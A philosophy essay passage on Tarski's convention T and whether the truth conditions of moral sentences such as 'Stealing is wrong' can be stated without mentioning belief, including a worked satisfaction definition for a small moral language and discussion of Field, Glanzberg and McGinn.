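# Tarski's T-schema and moral truth: can the truth conditions of ethical claims be stated without mentioning belief?

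## Moral sentences, truth conditions and belief

"Stealing is wrong" is a standard example of a moral sentence in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. A truth condition is what has to be so for a sentence to be true, and for this sentence one line seems enough to state it:

> "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if stealing is wrong.

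The left side names a sentence by putting it in quotation marks. The right side uses the same words, without the marks, to talk about stealing. Philosophers call a line of this form a T-sentence and the general pattern, "X is true if and only if p", the T-schema. Both are named after the logician Alfred Tarski, who held in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) that a good definition of truth for a language must imply the T-sentence for every sentence of that language. This requirement is known as convention T.

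The right side of "'Stealing is wrong' is true if and only if stealing is wrong" does not mention a speaker, a society, belief or approval. If it gives the whole truth condition, "Stealing is wrong" can be true or false whatever anyone thinks about stealing, and an old dispute would be settled with very little argument.

### Why exclude belief

Some facts depend on what people think and some do not. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. If everyone thought the diamond was not carbon, they would be wrong, but if everyone thought it was worth less, it would be worth less.

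Suppose that moral truth worked like the price, so that "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if most members of the speaker's society believe that stealing is wrong. The majority could then never be mistaken, because its belief would determine whether the sentence was true. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would be mistaken by definition, until enough people came to agree. If the truth of the sentence depended instead on what the speaker believes, nobody's moral beliefs could be mistaken.

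Few people treat their own moral views as infallible. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) that we think we can discover that our disapproval, however genuine, is misguided, and that it is hard to make sense of moral progress without some standard that our present opinions might fail to meet. How strongly common opinion supports this is less clear than philosophers often assume. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people take morality to be objective, but Joyce thinks that many of these studies instead measured whether people take the same moral standards to apply to everyone. A standard could apply to everyone and still owe its authority to somebody's attitudes. Belief-dependence implies infallibility as a matter of logic, but the conviction that infallibility is absurd relies on common opinion.

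The argument also works only against truth conditions that mention belief in the very claim at issue. It does not rule out "x is good if and only if Mary approves of x", because Mary could misjudge what she approves of, and so could everyone else. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Joyce makes the parallel point that Mary's believing something is distinct from anyone's judging that she believes it. Error about goodness therefore remains possible on the Mary theory, but only as error about what Mary approves of, which is hardly what people have in mind when they worry that they have got a moral question wrong.

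The demand also does not exclude every mention of minds. Utilitarians hold that an act is obligatory when it produces the most happiness, and happiness is a state of mind, yet everyone could be mistaken about which act produces the most of it. To lie is to say what one believes to be false, but "Lying is wrong" can still have a truth condition that leaves out beliefs about whether lying is wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Tropman, whose proposal Joyce reports, makes roughly this distinction. She counts a moral fact as objective if it does not depend solely on some actual or hypothetical person's beliefs about that moral matter, or on that person's attitudes towards the thing judged. The truth condition therefore has to leave out only people's opinions and feelings about the moral question itself.

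### Sentence, proposition, belief, assertion

Philosophers often speak of moral "judgments" as true or false, and Joyce points out that the word can refer to a state of mind, a sentence or an act of speech. Suppose that Ann tells her son, "Stealing is wrong." The sentence is a string of English words with a meaning. The French sentence "Voler est mal" expresses the same proposition, that stealing is wrong, which belongs to no particular language. Ann's belief is a state of mind that she had before she spoke and keeps while she sleeps. Her assertion is the act of putting the proposition forward as true at a particular moment.

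An actor can utter the sentence "Stealing is wrong" without asserting anything, and a liar can assert it without believing it. Someone who says "If stealing is wrong, then encouraging your brother to steal is wrong" uses the words "stealing is wrong" without asserting that it is. The word "belief" can mean either the state of believing or what is believed. When Ann's friend says that Ann's belief is true, the friend is normally endorsing what Ann believes, and Ann changing her mind tomorrow would not make the remark false.

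Marian David, in *Theories of truth*, lists sentences, statements, beliefs and propositions as the main candidates for truth bearers, the things that are true or false in the first place, and doubts that any single feature could explain truth for all of them. Tarski chose sentences, largely for convenience. He meant sentences with their meanings already fixed, since the same marks might mean something else in another language. Michael Glanzberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), considers the choice less important than it seemed a century ago. Glanzberg holds that sentences, propositions, beliefs and assertions are closely related, because each is meaningful and so can represent the world as being some way.

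If only beliefs could be true, most truths of arithmetic would have no bearer, because there are infinitely many of them and there will only ever be finitely many acts of believing. A moral truth that had never occurred to anyone would also be impossible. Propositions avoid this difficulty, and so do sentences, provided that the language includes sentences nobody has uttered.

Philosophers call a sentence truth-apt if it is the kind of sentence that can be true or false. "The cat is brown" is truth-apt even when the cat is black. "Is the cat brown?" and "Shut the door!" are meaningful but not truth-apt. "Stealing is wrong" has the grammatical form of "The cat is brown", while "Don't steal!" is a command like "Shut the door!" Much of metaethics depends on whether "Stealing is wrong" is truth-apt, as its grammar suggests.

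### Four views of "Stealing is wrong"

Cognitivists hold that moral judgments are beliefs and that moral sentences can be true or false. Realists, error theorists and subjectivists accept this, while expressivists traditionally reject it.

Moral realists take "Stealing is wrong" to report a fact, much as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and they think that some moral sentences are true. Sayre-McCord defines realism by these two claims alone. Joyce adds that the facts must not depend on what people think of them, and he calls this stronger view robust realism. Robust realists in particular have reason to keep belief out of the truth conditions of moral sentences.

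Error theorists agree that the sentence is meant to report a fact but hold that no such fact exists. On their view, "Stealing is wrong" ascribes to stealing a property, wrongness, that nothing has, so the sentence is untrue in the way that an atheist thinks "God loves you" is untrue. John Mackie, who coined the name in 1977, argued that moral talk commits us to objective values and that none exist.

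Subjectivists hold that a moral sentence states that the speaker, or some group, has a certain attitude. On the simplest version, "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", and it is true whenever the speaker disapproves. Two people who appear to contradict each other about stealing may then both be speaking the truth.

Expressivists explain the meaning of a moral sentence by the attitude a speaker expresses in using it. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this approach, compared "Stealing money is wrong" with the words "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, the speaker expresses disapproval without stating that he disapproves, just as a person who groans expresses pain without stating that he is in pain.

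The last two views are easy to confuse because both connect "Stealing is wrong" with disapproval. The subjectivist thinks that the sentence describes the speaker's mind, so it can be false if the speaker is insincere. Ayer thought that it describes nothing and so cannot be false. Expressivists usually distinguish attitudes from beliefs by what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* calls direction of fit. If the door is open and Ann believes that it is shut, her belief is mistaken, but if she merely wants it shut, nothing is wrong with her desire and the remedy is to shut the door. On this account, disapproval of stealing is more like the desire. However, not all expressivists have followed Ayer in denying that moral sentences can be true. According to Mark van Roojen (2015), in *Expressivism*, most contemporary expressivists aim to vindicate everyday moral practice,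 and that practice includes calling moral claims true.

### Two ideas of truth

Whether expressivists are entitled to call moral sentences true depends partly on what truth is. Correspondence theorists hold that a belief or sentence is true because it matches something in the world. In Glanzberg's example, the belief that Ramey sings is true because there is a fact made up of a person, Ramey, and the property of singing. Likewise, "Stealing is wrong" would need a fact made up of stealing and wrongness. A T-sentence would then be only the start of an explanation, because we would still need to know what that fact is and how words match it. Deflationary theorists hold that instances of the T-schema, or something close to them, are all there is to say about truth. On the disquotational version, calling "Stealing is wrong" true amounts to asserting that stealing is wrong. Anyone prepared to condemn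 stealing, including an expressivist, may then call the sentence true without any further commitment.

### Where belief can enter

The question whether moral truth involves belief is really several questions, because belief can enter an account of moral truth at four places.

1. Belief may be the thing that is true. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell came to doubt, around 1910, that there were such things as propositions, and they took beliefs to be the primary bearers of truth instead.
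2. Belief, or an attitude such as approval, may appear inside the truth condition, on the right side of "if and only if". The majority theory of stealing and the Mary theory of goodness both put it there, and so does subjectivism.
3. Belief may be a requirement on which sentences can be true at all. Many philosophers have thought that a sentence is truth-apt only if speakers use it to express beliefs. If they are right, and if "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and no belief, then the sentence has no truth condition of any kind.
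4. Belief may belong to the evidence for what a sentence means, or to the explanation of why it means that. Donald Davidson described an interpreter who sets out to understand a foreign language from scratch. The interpreter notes which sentences the speakers hold true, meaning which ones they accept as true, and looks for a theory that assigns truth conditions to those sentences and makes the speakers' beliefs largely correct.

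An account can include belief in one of these places and exclude it from the others. Moore and Russell held that a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. On their theory, beliefs are the things that are true, but a belief that Ramey sings is made true by the fact that he sings, which does not depend on whether anyone believes it. Davidson's interpreter relies on the speakers' beliefs throughout but may still arrive at "'Voler est mal' is true if and only if stealing is wrong", which does not mention speakers. A subjectivist can do the reverse, treating sentences as the things that are true and including the speaker's disapproval in their truth conditions.

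The third place on the list is different because it concerns whether there is a truth condition to state. A philosopher who accepts the requirement and also thinks that moral sentences express only attitudes will agree that no belief belongs on the right side of the T-sentence for stealing, but will deny that the T-sentence gives a moral claim a truth condition. A T-sentence that doesn't mention belief therefore bears most directly on the second place. Whether moral truth is free of belief may have a different answer at each of the other three.

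## What Tarski's convention T requires of a truth definition

Tarski worked out his requirement in *The Concept of Truth in Formalized Languages*, a monograph published in Polish in 1933 and in English in 1956. *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (Tarski 1944) explains the main ideas informally for philosophers. In both works he wanted to define "true" for the sentences of one particular language in a way that captured a notion people already have. The 1944 paper traces that notion to Aristotle, on whose account people speak truly when they describe things as they are. Tarski asked that a definition of truth be both formally correct and materially adequate.

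According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, a formally correct definition should have the form "For all x, x is true if and only if ...", followed by a condition on x that does not contain the word "true". This rules out "A sentence is true if and only if what it says is true". Tarski would also have rejected "A sentence is true if and only if it denotes a fact", because "denotes" is a semantic term, a word for a relation between expressions and what they are about, and he wanted to introduce all such terms by definition. The definition could use logic, set theory, names for the language's expressions, and any terms the language already contained.

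A definition can have the right form and still fail. In *Tarski's Convention T*, the logicians Corcoran and Weber give the example "x is true if and only if x is identical with x", which makes every expression true. A definition must also be materially adequate, meaning that it fits the notion it is meant to capture, and convention T is Tarski's test for this.

### A pattern, its instances and a test

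The T-schema is a pattern, not a statement, and filling its two gaps produces a T-sentence. Tarski called each T-sentence a "partial definition" of truth because it explains what truth amounts to for only one sentence. The T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong" does not settle whether stealing is wrong.

Convention T is a condition on definitions of truth. In the 1956 wording, which Corcoran and Weber reproduce, a formally correct definition of "true" is adequate if it implies every T-sentence for the language and also implies that only sentences are true. The left side of a T-sentence applies "true" to a sentence of the language, and the right side is "the expression which forms the translation of this sentence into the metalanguage", the language in which we give the definition. Convention T does not itself define truth for any language, but we can use it to test a proposed definition and reject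 it if even one T-sentence does not follow from it.

A satisfactory definition must imply all the partial definitions, and for a small enough language we can produce one by joining them together. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "Stealing is wrong" and "Helping is wrong". Then a sentence of this language is true if and only if either it is "Stealing is wrong" and stealing is wrong, or it is "Helping is wrong" and helping is wrong. In his 1969 magazine article *Truth and Proof*, Tarski described the same procedure for a language of 1,000 sentences and accepted the result as a proper definition.

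The procedure fails for a language with infinitely many sentences, because the list never ends. The single line "For every p, 'p' is true if and only if p" does not cover all the cases either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* explains that the letter inside the quotation marks is not a variable that "for every p" can apply to. Putting quotation marks around "p" names the letter, just as putting them around "cat" names the word.

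T-sentences can also look circular, since "stealing" occurs on both sides. Tarski answered that the word has a different role on each side. On the right it is the subject of a sentence about stealing, while on the left it is only part of the spelling of a name. We could replace that name with a letter-by-letter description of the sentence, as three words of which the first begins with S, T and E, and so on, and then say that the sentence fitting that description is true if and only if stealing is wrong. This would mean the same thing but use the word "stealing" only once.

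### The liar

So far nothing prevents us from asking for all the T-sentences of English at once, in English. Tarski thought that this demand leads to a contradiction, and he showed it with a version of the ancient paradox of the liar that he credited to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. In the 1944 paper, line 31 of page 347 consists of a sentence to this effect:

> The sentence on line 31 of page 347 is not true.

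Call this sentence s. The argument has three steps.

1. By the T-schema, s is true if and only if the sentence on line 31 of page 347 is not true.
2. Anyone can look at the page and see that s is the sentence on line 31 of page 347.
3. We may therefore write "s" in place of the description in step 1. The result is that s is true if and only if s is not true.

If s is the sentence "s is not true", then s is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski took this contradiction seriously. Each step leading to it seems sound, so at least one of the assumptions behind those steps must be rejected.

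Tarski found that the liar paradox depends on two essential assumptions. The first is that the language can name its own sentences, contains the word "true" for them, and allows speakers to assert all the T-sentences. Tarski called such a language semantically closed. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. The argument also relies on an observation about a printed page, but Tarski noted that logicians can construct the paradox without one. He was not willing to change logic, and he concluded that nobody should define truth for a semantically closed language within that language.

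Tarski therefore worked with two languages. The object language is the one whose sentences we call true or false, and the metalanguage is the one in which we do so. If we want to ask which sentences of the metalanguage are true, it becomes the object language, and we need a further metalanguage. To state the T-sentences, a metalanguage must have a name for every sentence of the object language and must contain each of those sentences or a translation of it. Tarski proved that its logical resources must also be greater than those of the object language, because otherwise the liar paradox would arise again.

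The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) explains why the separation helps. If we define "true in L" for an object language L, no sentence of L can deny its own truth in L, because the words "true in L" do not belong to L. We may be able to write a sentence in the metalanguage which states that it is itself not true in L. But that sentence is not a sentence of L, so no T-sentence for L applies to it. It is true, and no contradiction follows.

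### Why not English?

Everyday English contains the word "true", has the means to name its own sentences, and seems to license every T-sentence. These features cast doubt on its consistency, but Tarski thought the question of consistency has no exact meaning for English, because nobody can say precisely which strings of words are English sentences or which sentences speakers are entitled to assert. An exclamation, for example, may serve as a sentence in one context and not in another. He conjectured only that an exact language built to resemble English as closely as possible would be inconsistent.

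For the same reasons, Tarski offered no exact definition of truth for English. He thought we could only approximate one, by replacing a portion of English with a language that has an exactly specified structure and differs from it as little as possible.

Many logicians have since found Tarski's separation of languages too strict. In the doctoral thesis *Truth and Meaning*, Koreň (2011) reports that Tarski's solution to the paradoxes is no longer the dominant one, partly because Saul Kripke persuaded many people in 1975 that speakers' uses of "true" cannot always be assigned to definite levels. If Ann says that everything Ben says about ethics is false, and Ben says the same about Ann, then Ann's "false" would have to belong to a language above Ben's, and Ben's to a language above Ann's.

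This dispute has little effect on "Stealing is wrong", which contains no semantic word and belongs to the lowest level on any account. It would matter for "It is wrong to assert what is not true". The liar paradox does not arise in a fragment of moral English that leaves out such sentences, and we can carry out Tarski's construction in full for that fragment.

### A small moral language

Let L be a language with two names, "stealing" and "helping", one predicate, "is wrong", the words "not", "or" and "some", and the letter "x", which marks a gap. "Stealing is wrong", "helping is wrong" and "x is wrong" are formulas of L. If A and B are formulas, so are "not A", "(A or B)" and "some x A". A sentence of L is a formula in which every "x" falls within the scope of a "some x". In L, the sentence "Some x x is wrong" means "Something is wrong", and "Not helping is wrong" means "Helping is not wrong".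 The metalanguage is English, and we restrict the discussion to kinds of action, so "something" means "some kind of action".

L has infinitely many sentences, because we can always add another "or" or "not", so we can't define truth for it by listing T-sentences. We can instead say when the shortest sentences are true and how the truth of longer ones depends on the truth of their parts. This works for "not" and "or", but it fails for "some". Removing "some x" from "some x x is wrong" leaves "x is wrong", where "x" marks a gap, so it is neither true nor false.

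Tarski's solution was to begin with a different notion. An object satisfies a phrase with a gap if, roughly, the phrase holds of that object, as snow satisfies "x is white". We cannot explain this by saying that snow satisfies "x is white" because "Snow is white" is true, since we want to define truth by means of satisfaction and would be going in a circle. We have to lay satisfaction down directly, starting with the shortest formulas. For L eight clauses are enough, where o is any kind of action:

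1. Relative to o, the name "stealing" stands for stealing.
2. Relative to o, the name "helping" stands for helping.
3. Relative to o, the letter "x" stands for o.
4. o satisfies a formula made up of a name or "x" followed by "is wrong" if and only if what the name or letter stands for, relative to o, is wrong.
5. o satisfies "not A" if and only if o does not satisfy A.
6. o satisfies "(A or B)" if and only if o satisfies A or o satisfies B.
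7. o satisfies "some x A" if and only if at least one kind of action satisfies A.
8. A formula is true in L if and only if it is a sentence of L and every kind of action satisfies it.

The last clause looks odd because it is hard to see what it could mean for gardening to satisfy "Stealing is wrong". By clauses 1 and 4, gardening satisfies the sentence if and only if stealing is wrong, because "stealing" stands for stealing whatever o is. The same holds for every other kind of action, so either all of them satisfy the sentence or none do. The choice of o makes a difference only when a formula has an open gap.

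Clause 8 requires the formula to be a sentence because the definition would otherwise count some formulas that are not sentences as true, contrary to the second condition in convention T. For example, every kind of action satisfies "(x is wrong or not x is wrong)", but this formula has open gaps, so it is not a sentence that anyone could assert. Tarski remarked in the monograph that the second condition "is not essential", because one can always restrict a definition to sentences afterwards. Corcoran and Weber find this puzzling, since his own definition includes the restriction, and they argue that he needed it.

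L is simpler than the language of classes and class inclusion that takes up about half of Tarski's monograph. That language needs many variables, so Tarski defined satisfaction using infinite sequences of objects, with one place in the sequence for each variable. Because L has only one variable, single objects can satisfy its formulas.

Clauses 5 to 7 also have "satisfies" on both sides, which a formally correct definition may not have. Tarski knew how to remove it from the right side, by saying that o satisfies A if and only if o stands to A in some relation that obeys clauses 4 to 7. This requires a metalanguage in which, unlike in L, we can speak about relations between things and formulas in general.

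### Two derivations

Convention T requires the clauses to imply a T-sentence for each sentence of L. Here is the derivation for "Helping is not wrong".

1. "Not helping is wrong" is a sentence of L, so it is true if and only if every kind of action satisfies it (clause 8).
2. Any kind of action o satisfies "not helping is wrong" if and only if o does not satisfy "helping is wrong" (clause 5).
3. o satisfies "helping is wrong" if and only if what "helping" stands for is wrong (clause 4).
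4. "Helping" stands for helping (clause 2).
5. So o satisfies "helping is wrong" if and only if helping is wrong (lines 3 and 4).
6. So o satisfies "not helping is wrong" if and only if helping is not wrong (lines 2 and 5).
7. The right side of line 6 does not depend on o. So every kind of action satisfies "not helping is wrong" if and only if helping is not wrong.
8. So "not helping is wrong" is true if and only if helping is not wrong (lines 1 and 7).

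The derivation for "Something is wrong" uses the gap.

1. "Some x x is wrong" is a sentence of L, so it is true if and only if every kind of action satisfies it (clause 8).
2. Any kind of action o satisfies "some x x is wrong" if and only if at least one kind of action satisfies "x is wrong" (clause 7).
3. A kind of action satisfies "x is wrong" if and only if what "x" stands for, relative to that kind of action, is wrong (clause 4).
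4. Relative to a kind of action, "x" stands for that kind of action itself (clause 3).
5. So a kind of action satisfies "x is wrong" if and only if it is wrong (lines 3 and 4).
6. So o satisfies "some x x is wrong" if and only if at least one kind of action is wrong (lines 2 and 5).
7. Again the right side does not depend on o. So every kind of action satisfies the sentence if and only if at least one kind of action is wrong.
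8. So "some x x is wrong" is true if and only if something is wrong (lines 1 and 7).

Neither derivation uses information about whether helping or anything else is wrong, and neither mentions a speaker or an opinion. The same clauses yield a T-sentence for every sentence of L. One can prove this by induction on the length of formulas.

### The moral word on the right

All the moral content in both derivations comes from clause 4, which has "is wrong" in quotation marks on the left and the same words without quotation marks on the right. Tarski allowed this. He let the metalanguage take over the terms of the object language without definition, but he wanted to keep out undefined semantic terms. A truth definition for a language about right and wrong may therefore use the word "wrong", just as one for a language about snow may use the word "white".

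The definition is therefore not an analysis of wrongness. Someone who did not know what "wrong" means would learn nothing from clause 4 about what makes an act wrong, and the clause neither supports nor undermines the view that wrong acts are the ones that cause needless suffering. The eight clauses define "true in L". They specify how the truth of "Something is wrong" depends on which things are wrong, and they presuppose that we understand what it is for a thing to be wrong.

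Stating the definition also requires a metalanguage that can translate "is wrong". An anthropologist whose metalanguage contained only the vocabulary of physics and psychology could write the left side of clause 4, but could complete the right side only if some phrase in that vocabulary meant the same as "is wrong". Whether any phrase does is an old question in metaethics, and convention T does not answer it.

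### The sentence itself, or a translation

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the wrong kinds of action happen to be exactly the kinds that most people condemn. Somebody might then rewrite clause 4 so that o satisfies "x is wrong" if and only if most people condemn o, and make the same change for the two names. The rewritten clauses imply this line:

> "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if most people condemn stealing.

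Given the supposition, the line is correct. "If and only if" in Tarski's schema requires only that both sides be true or both be false, so "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is also correct. The rewritten definition applies "true" to exactly the same sentences of L as the original.

It still fails the test. "Most people condemn stealing" is neither the sentence "Stealing is wrong" nor a translation of it, so the line is not a T-sentence. The genuine T-sentence does not follow from the rewritten clauses. Corcoran and Weber stress that a definition can be true, in that it applies to all and only the true sentences, without being adequate in Tarski's sense. Corcoran had earlier taken adequacy to mean only truth.

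The genuine T-sentences would follow from the rewritten clauses if someone added to the metalanguage the axiom that a kind of action is wrong if and only if most people condemn it. Convention T allows this because it concerns what we can prove in the metalanguage, and the proofs may use its axioms. But that axiom is a substantial thesis about morality, so whoever adds it has to defend it on other grounds, whereas the original clause 4 gives the T-sentences without it.

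A subjectivist has a more direct way to bring the speaker's attitude into the truth condition. If "Stealing is wrong" really meant "I disapprove of stealing", the second sentence would translate the first and could properly stand on the right side of the speaker's T-sentence. Convention T does not refute this view, but makes it depend on whether the translation is correct, and Tarski said little to help settle that. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoided explaining what the meaning of an expression is. Davidson later could not take translation for granted, because he hoped to explain meaning in terms of truth. The question of translation hardly arises when the object language is part of the metalanguage, since the right side is then the sentence that the left side names.

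In *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972), Hartry Field asks for less than Tarski does. He counts a translation of a word as adequate if it contains no semantic terms and applies to the same things, so "Germany" is an adequate translation of "Deutschland" and "Bertrand Russell" is not. By this standard "is condemned by most people" would translate "is wrong" if most people condemned all and only wrong acts. Field's standard is enough for his purpose, which was to make sure that "true" applies to the right sentences, but not for stating what has to be so for "Stealing is wrong" to be true. Most people might stop condemning stealing tomorrow, and subjectivists and realists disagree about whether the sentence would then be false. The idea that a T-sentence keeps belief out of moral truth therefore depends on Tarski's stricter demand for a translation.

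### Only one extension

The extension of a word is the collection of things to which it applies. Tarski held that convention T fixes the extension of "true" uniquely, so that any two adequate definitions for the same language apply to the same sentences. Suppose two definitions of "true" for L, "true-1" and "true-2", both satisfy the convention. The first implies that "Stealing is wrong" is true-1 if and only if stealing is wrong, and the second implies that it is true-2 if and only if stealing is wrong. So it is true-1 if and only if it is true-2. The same holds for every other sentence of L, and both definitions exclude everything that is not a sentence, so they have the same extension.

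Definitions that satisfy convention T may look quite different from each other. Tarski gave two for his language of classes, one that uses satisfaction and another that describes the form of the true sentences. People can also agree on the extension in this sense but disagree about which sentences are in it. For example, two people who disagree about eating meat can accept the same definition of truth for a language that contains "Eating meat is wrong". They agree that this sentence belongs to the extension if and only if eating meat is wrong, but still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong.

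The claim presupposes that the sentences of the language are fit to be true or false. Since either every kind of action satisfies a sentence of L or none does, exactly one of "stealing is wrong" and "not stealing is wrong" comes out true. Tarski regarded this as a merit, because it allowed him to prove general laws of truth, such as the law that one of any two contradictory sentences is true. An error theorist can accept this result by holding that "not stealing is wrong" is true, so long as "not wrong" does not mean "permissible". Ayer could not accept it, since on his view neither sentence is true or false. Field makes the presupposition explicit by accepting that every T-sentence holds only where the object language is part of the metalanguage and has no sentences that are paradoxical or ambiguous or that lack a truth value. Anyone who uses Tarski's construction to show that moral sentences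 have truth conditions has therefore already assumed much of what Ayer denied.

### Field's objection

Tarski hoped his method would do more than state truth conditions. In the 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers distrusted words such as "true" and "denotes", which seemed to have no place in a physical description of the world. Tarski thought he had made these words scientifically acceptable by defining them without any undefined semantic terms. In one essay he wrote that the problem of putting semantics on a scientific basis was "completely solved".

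Field argues that Tarski solved only half of the problem. Clauses 1, 2 and 4 could have kept the semantic words. A name would then stand for whatever it denotes, and o would satisfy "x is wrong" if and only if the predicate "is wrong" applies to o. The definition would explain the truth of every sentence of L in terms of two further notions, the denotation of names and the application of predicates. Field credits Tarski with this much and considers it a real achievement, because it shows how the truth of a complicated sentence depends on features of its simplest words.

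Tarski's own definitions contain no such words, and neither do the eight clauses, but only because they list what each word stands for. "Stealing" stands for stealing and "helping" stands for helping. A list for German would pair "Deutschland" with Germany, "Frankreich" with France, and so on for every name. The list does not explain what connects the sound "Deutschland" with a country.

Field draws a comparison with valence in chemistry, a number that reflects how an element's atoms combine with others. Late in the nineteenth century, a chemist could have "defined" valence by listing each element with its number, such as +1 for potassium and -2 for sulphur. The list would have been correct, but it would not have shown that valence is a physical matter. Chemists looked for the structure in atoms that determines valence, and found it early in the twentieth century. If a correct list were enough,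 Field adds, we could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every pair of a witch and her victim, as long as witches cast only a finite number of spells.

A list also has practical drawbacks. If we add the name "lying" to L, we have to rewrite the definition, whereas a clause that mentions denotation would already cover the new name. We also need a new list for each language, so "denotes" seems to mean one thing for English and another for German. And a list doesn't show what words would have denoted if speakers had used them differently. If English speakers had used "stealing" for what we call helping, clause 1 would still pair the word with stealing.

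Koreň replies that Tarski's definitions leave out the basis of meaning by design, and that this is a strength. He thinks it is useful to separate the question of how the truth of sentences depends on what their words stand for from the question of what makes those words stand for anything. Tarski addressed the first question for languages whose words already had meanings, so philosophers who disagree about the second can use the same formal structure.

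The reply defends the definitions convincingly, but it is less convincing as a defence of Tarski's boast about them, because the boast concerned the second inquiry. Convention T also survives Field's criticism. Field concedes that, under the conditions he lays down, any definition that satisfies the convention is correct, but he denies that a correct definition must reduce truth to something physical. Somebody who wants only to state the truth condition of "Stealing is wrong" doesn't need such a reduction, so the list is enough.

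Field's question remains, and it is harder to answer for "wrong" than for "Germany". He hoped that causal theories, like those Kripke and others were then developing, would explain how words connect with things. The word "muon" applies to muons, a type of subatomic particle, partly because muons affected the instruments of the physicists who introduced the word, and other speakers learned it from them. A similar account of "wrong" would require the wrongness of acts to have effects on speakers, and philosophers dispute whether it has any. Another account could begin with speakers' attitudes, such as their readiness to condemn. A philosopher who gave that account could accept all eight clauses, none of which mentions an attitude, and would bring in attitudes only to explain why clause 4 is right for English.

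## Whether T-sentences say anything about belief

A T-sentence mentions belief only if the sentence it is about mentions belief. "Stealing is wrong" is about stealing, and so is the right side of its T-sentence. "Sam believes that stealing is wrong" is about Sam, and for that sentence the T-schema gives:

> "Sam believes that stealing is wrong" is true if and only if Sam believes that stealing is wrong.

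Belief appears on the right side of this T-sentence because the sentence quoted on the left is about belief. The schema repeats a sentence's subject matter without adding to it.

### Four cases

Whether stealing is wrong and whether Sam believes it is are separate questions, so there are four combinations of answers. For each combination, we can use the T-sentences for "Stealing is wrong" and "Sam believes that stealing is wrong" to work out whether each sentence is true.

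| Is stealing wrong? | Does Sam believe that it is? | "Stealing is wrong" | "Sam believes that stealing is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | True | False |
| No | Yes | False | True |
| No | No | False | False |

The third column matches the first, and the fourth matches the second. If Sam changes his mind, only the fourth column changes. If we replaced Sam with everybody in his society, or with everybody who has ever lived, "Stealing is wrong" would still be true in exactly the cases where stealing is wrong.

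The table lists all four combinations as possible, but the T-sentence does not guarantee that they are. Someone who thinks Sam's belief makes stealing wrong could accept the T-sentence and deny that Sam could ever be mistaken about stealing. This view is a theory about wrongness, like the axiom that wrong actions are the ones most people condemn, and the T-sentence neither contains nor excludes it.

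A different proposal leaves wrongness independent of belief but says that "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if Sam believes that stealing is wrong. Suppose that stealing is not wrong but Sam thinks it is. The proposal then makes "Stealing is wrong" true although stealing is not wrong. Tarski noticed in 1944 that every rival conception of truth has consequences of this kind. One that conflicts with his own about "Snow is white" implies that this sentence is true if and only if snow is not white. He thought this sounded paradoxical, though he would not call it absurd. Anyone who wants moral truth to depend on belief therefore does better to make wrongness depend on belief and keep the T-sentence.

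### Belief compared with proof

A T-sentence combines two conditionals:

- If "Stealing is wrong" is true, then stealing is wrong.
- If stealing is wrong, then "Stealing is wrong" is true.

Colin McGinn proposed to define truth by conditionals of the first kind alone. He held that truth is the only property of a proposition from which we can deduce the fact that the proposition states. Glanzberg (2003) replies in *Truth, Disquotation, and Expression* that proof has the same feature. If a mathematical system is sound, meaning that it proves only what is so, then we can deduce a proposition from the fact that the system proves it.

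If something is so, then the sentence stating it is true, but it does not follow that anyone can prove it. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a system for arithmetic cannot prove some true sentences. Tarski also concluded from his own definition of truth that, in all but very elementary branches of mathematics, every provable sentence is true but some true sentences are not provable.

The T-schema can fail in both directions if "is true" is replaced with "is believed by Sam". Sam may believe that stealing is wrong when it isn't, and stealing may be wrong without Sam believing it, because he may never have thought about it. Proof and knowledge are more like truth than belief is, because they fail in only one direction. Nobody can know that stealing is wrong unless it is, but stealing could be wrong without anyone knowing.

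Both conditionals would hold for every sentence only if the believer made no mistakes and overlooked nothing, and so believed exactly what is true. We could not tell from this alone whether the person was very good at finding out which acts are wrong or whether the person's believing them wrong made them wrong.

Glanzberg has a further reason for keeping both conditionals. Suppose Ann says several things about ethics, including that stealing is wrong and that cruelty is wrong, and we agree with each of them. To conclude that everything Ann said is true, we have to get from "stealing is wrong" to "'Stealing is wrong' is true". The first conditional does not allow this step, and Glanzberg notes that with it alone we could never conclude that anything is true.

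McGinn objects that the second conditional breaks down for sentences that are neither true nor false, as Ayer thought moral sentences were. Glanzberg answers that on the most common logical treatment of such sentences, "If stealing is wrong, then stealing is wrong" would not be true either, and neither would McGinn's own conditional. He suggests that we could replace the T-schema with two rules, one that lets us infer from a sentence that it is true and one that lets us infer the sentence from the claim that it is true. These rules never lead from a truth to something untrue, even if moral sentences have no truth value, so obeying the rules does not show that any moral sentence is true or false.

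### When the thing that is true is a belief

People often call beliefs true, which may be the simplest reason a T-sentence can seem to leave something out. Tarski's 1944 paper lists judgments and beliefs, along with sentences and propositions, among the things people call true. In his 1969 article, he mentioned true beliefs alongside true emotions and the inner truth of a work of art, and set them all aside to discuss sentences. He did not think this choice ruled out extending the notion of truth to other things later.

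Extending it to beliefs is easy:

> Sam's belief that stealing is wrong is true if and only if stealing is wrong.

The belief is on the left side because it is what we are assessing. The right side is the same as in the T-sentence for "Stealing is wrong". If Ann shares Sam's belief, we can put her name on the left without changing the right side.

We need to distinguish this from a claim that sounds much like it:

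> Sam has a true belief that stealing is wrong if and only if Sam believes that stealing is wrong and stealing is wrong.

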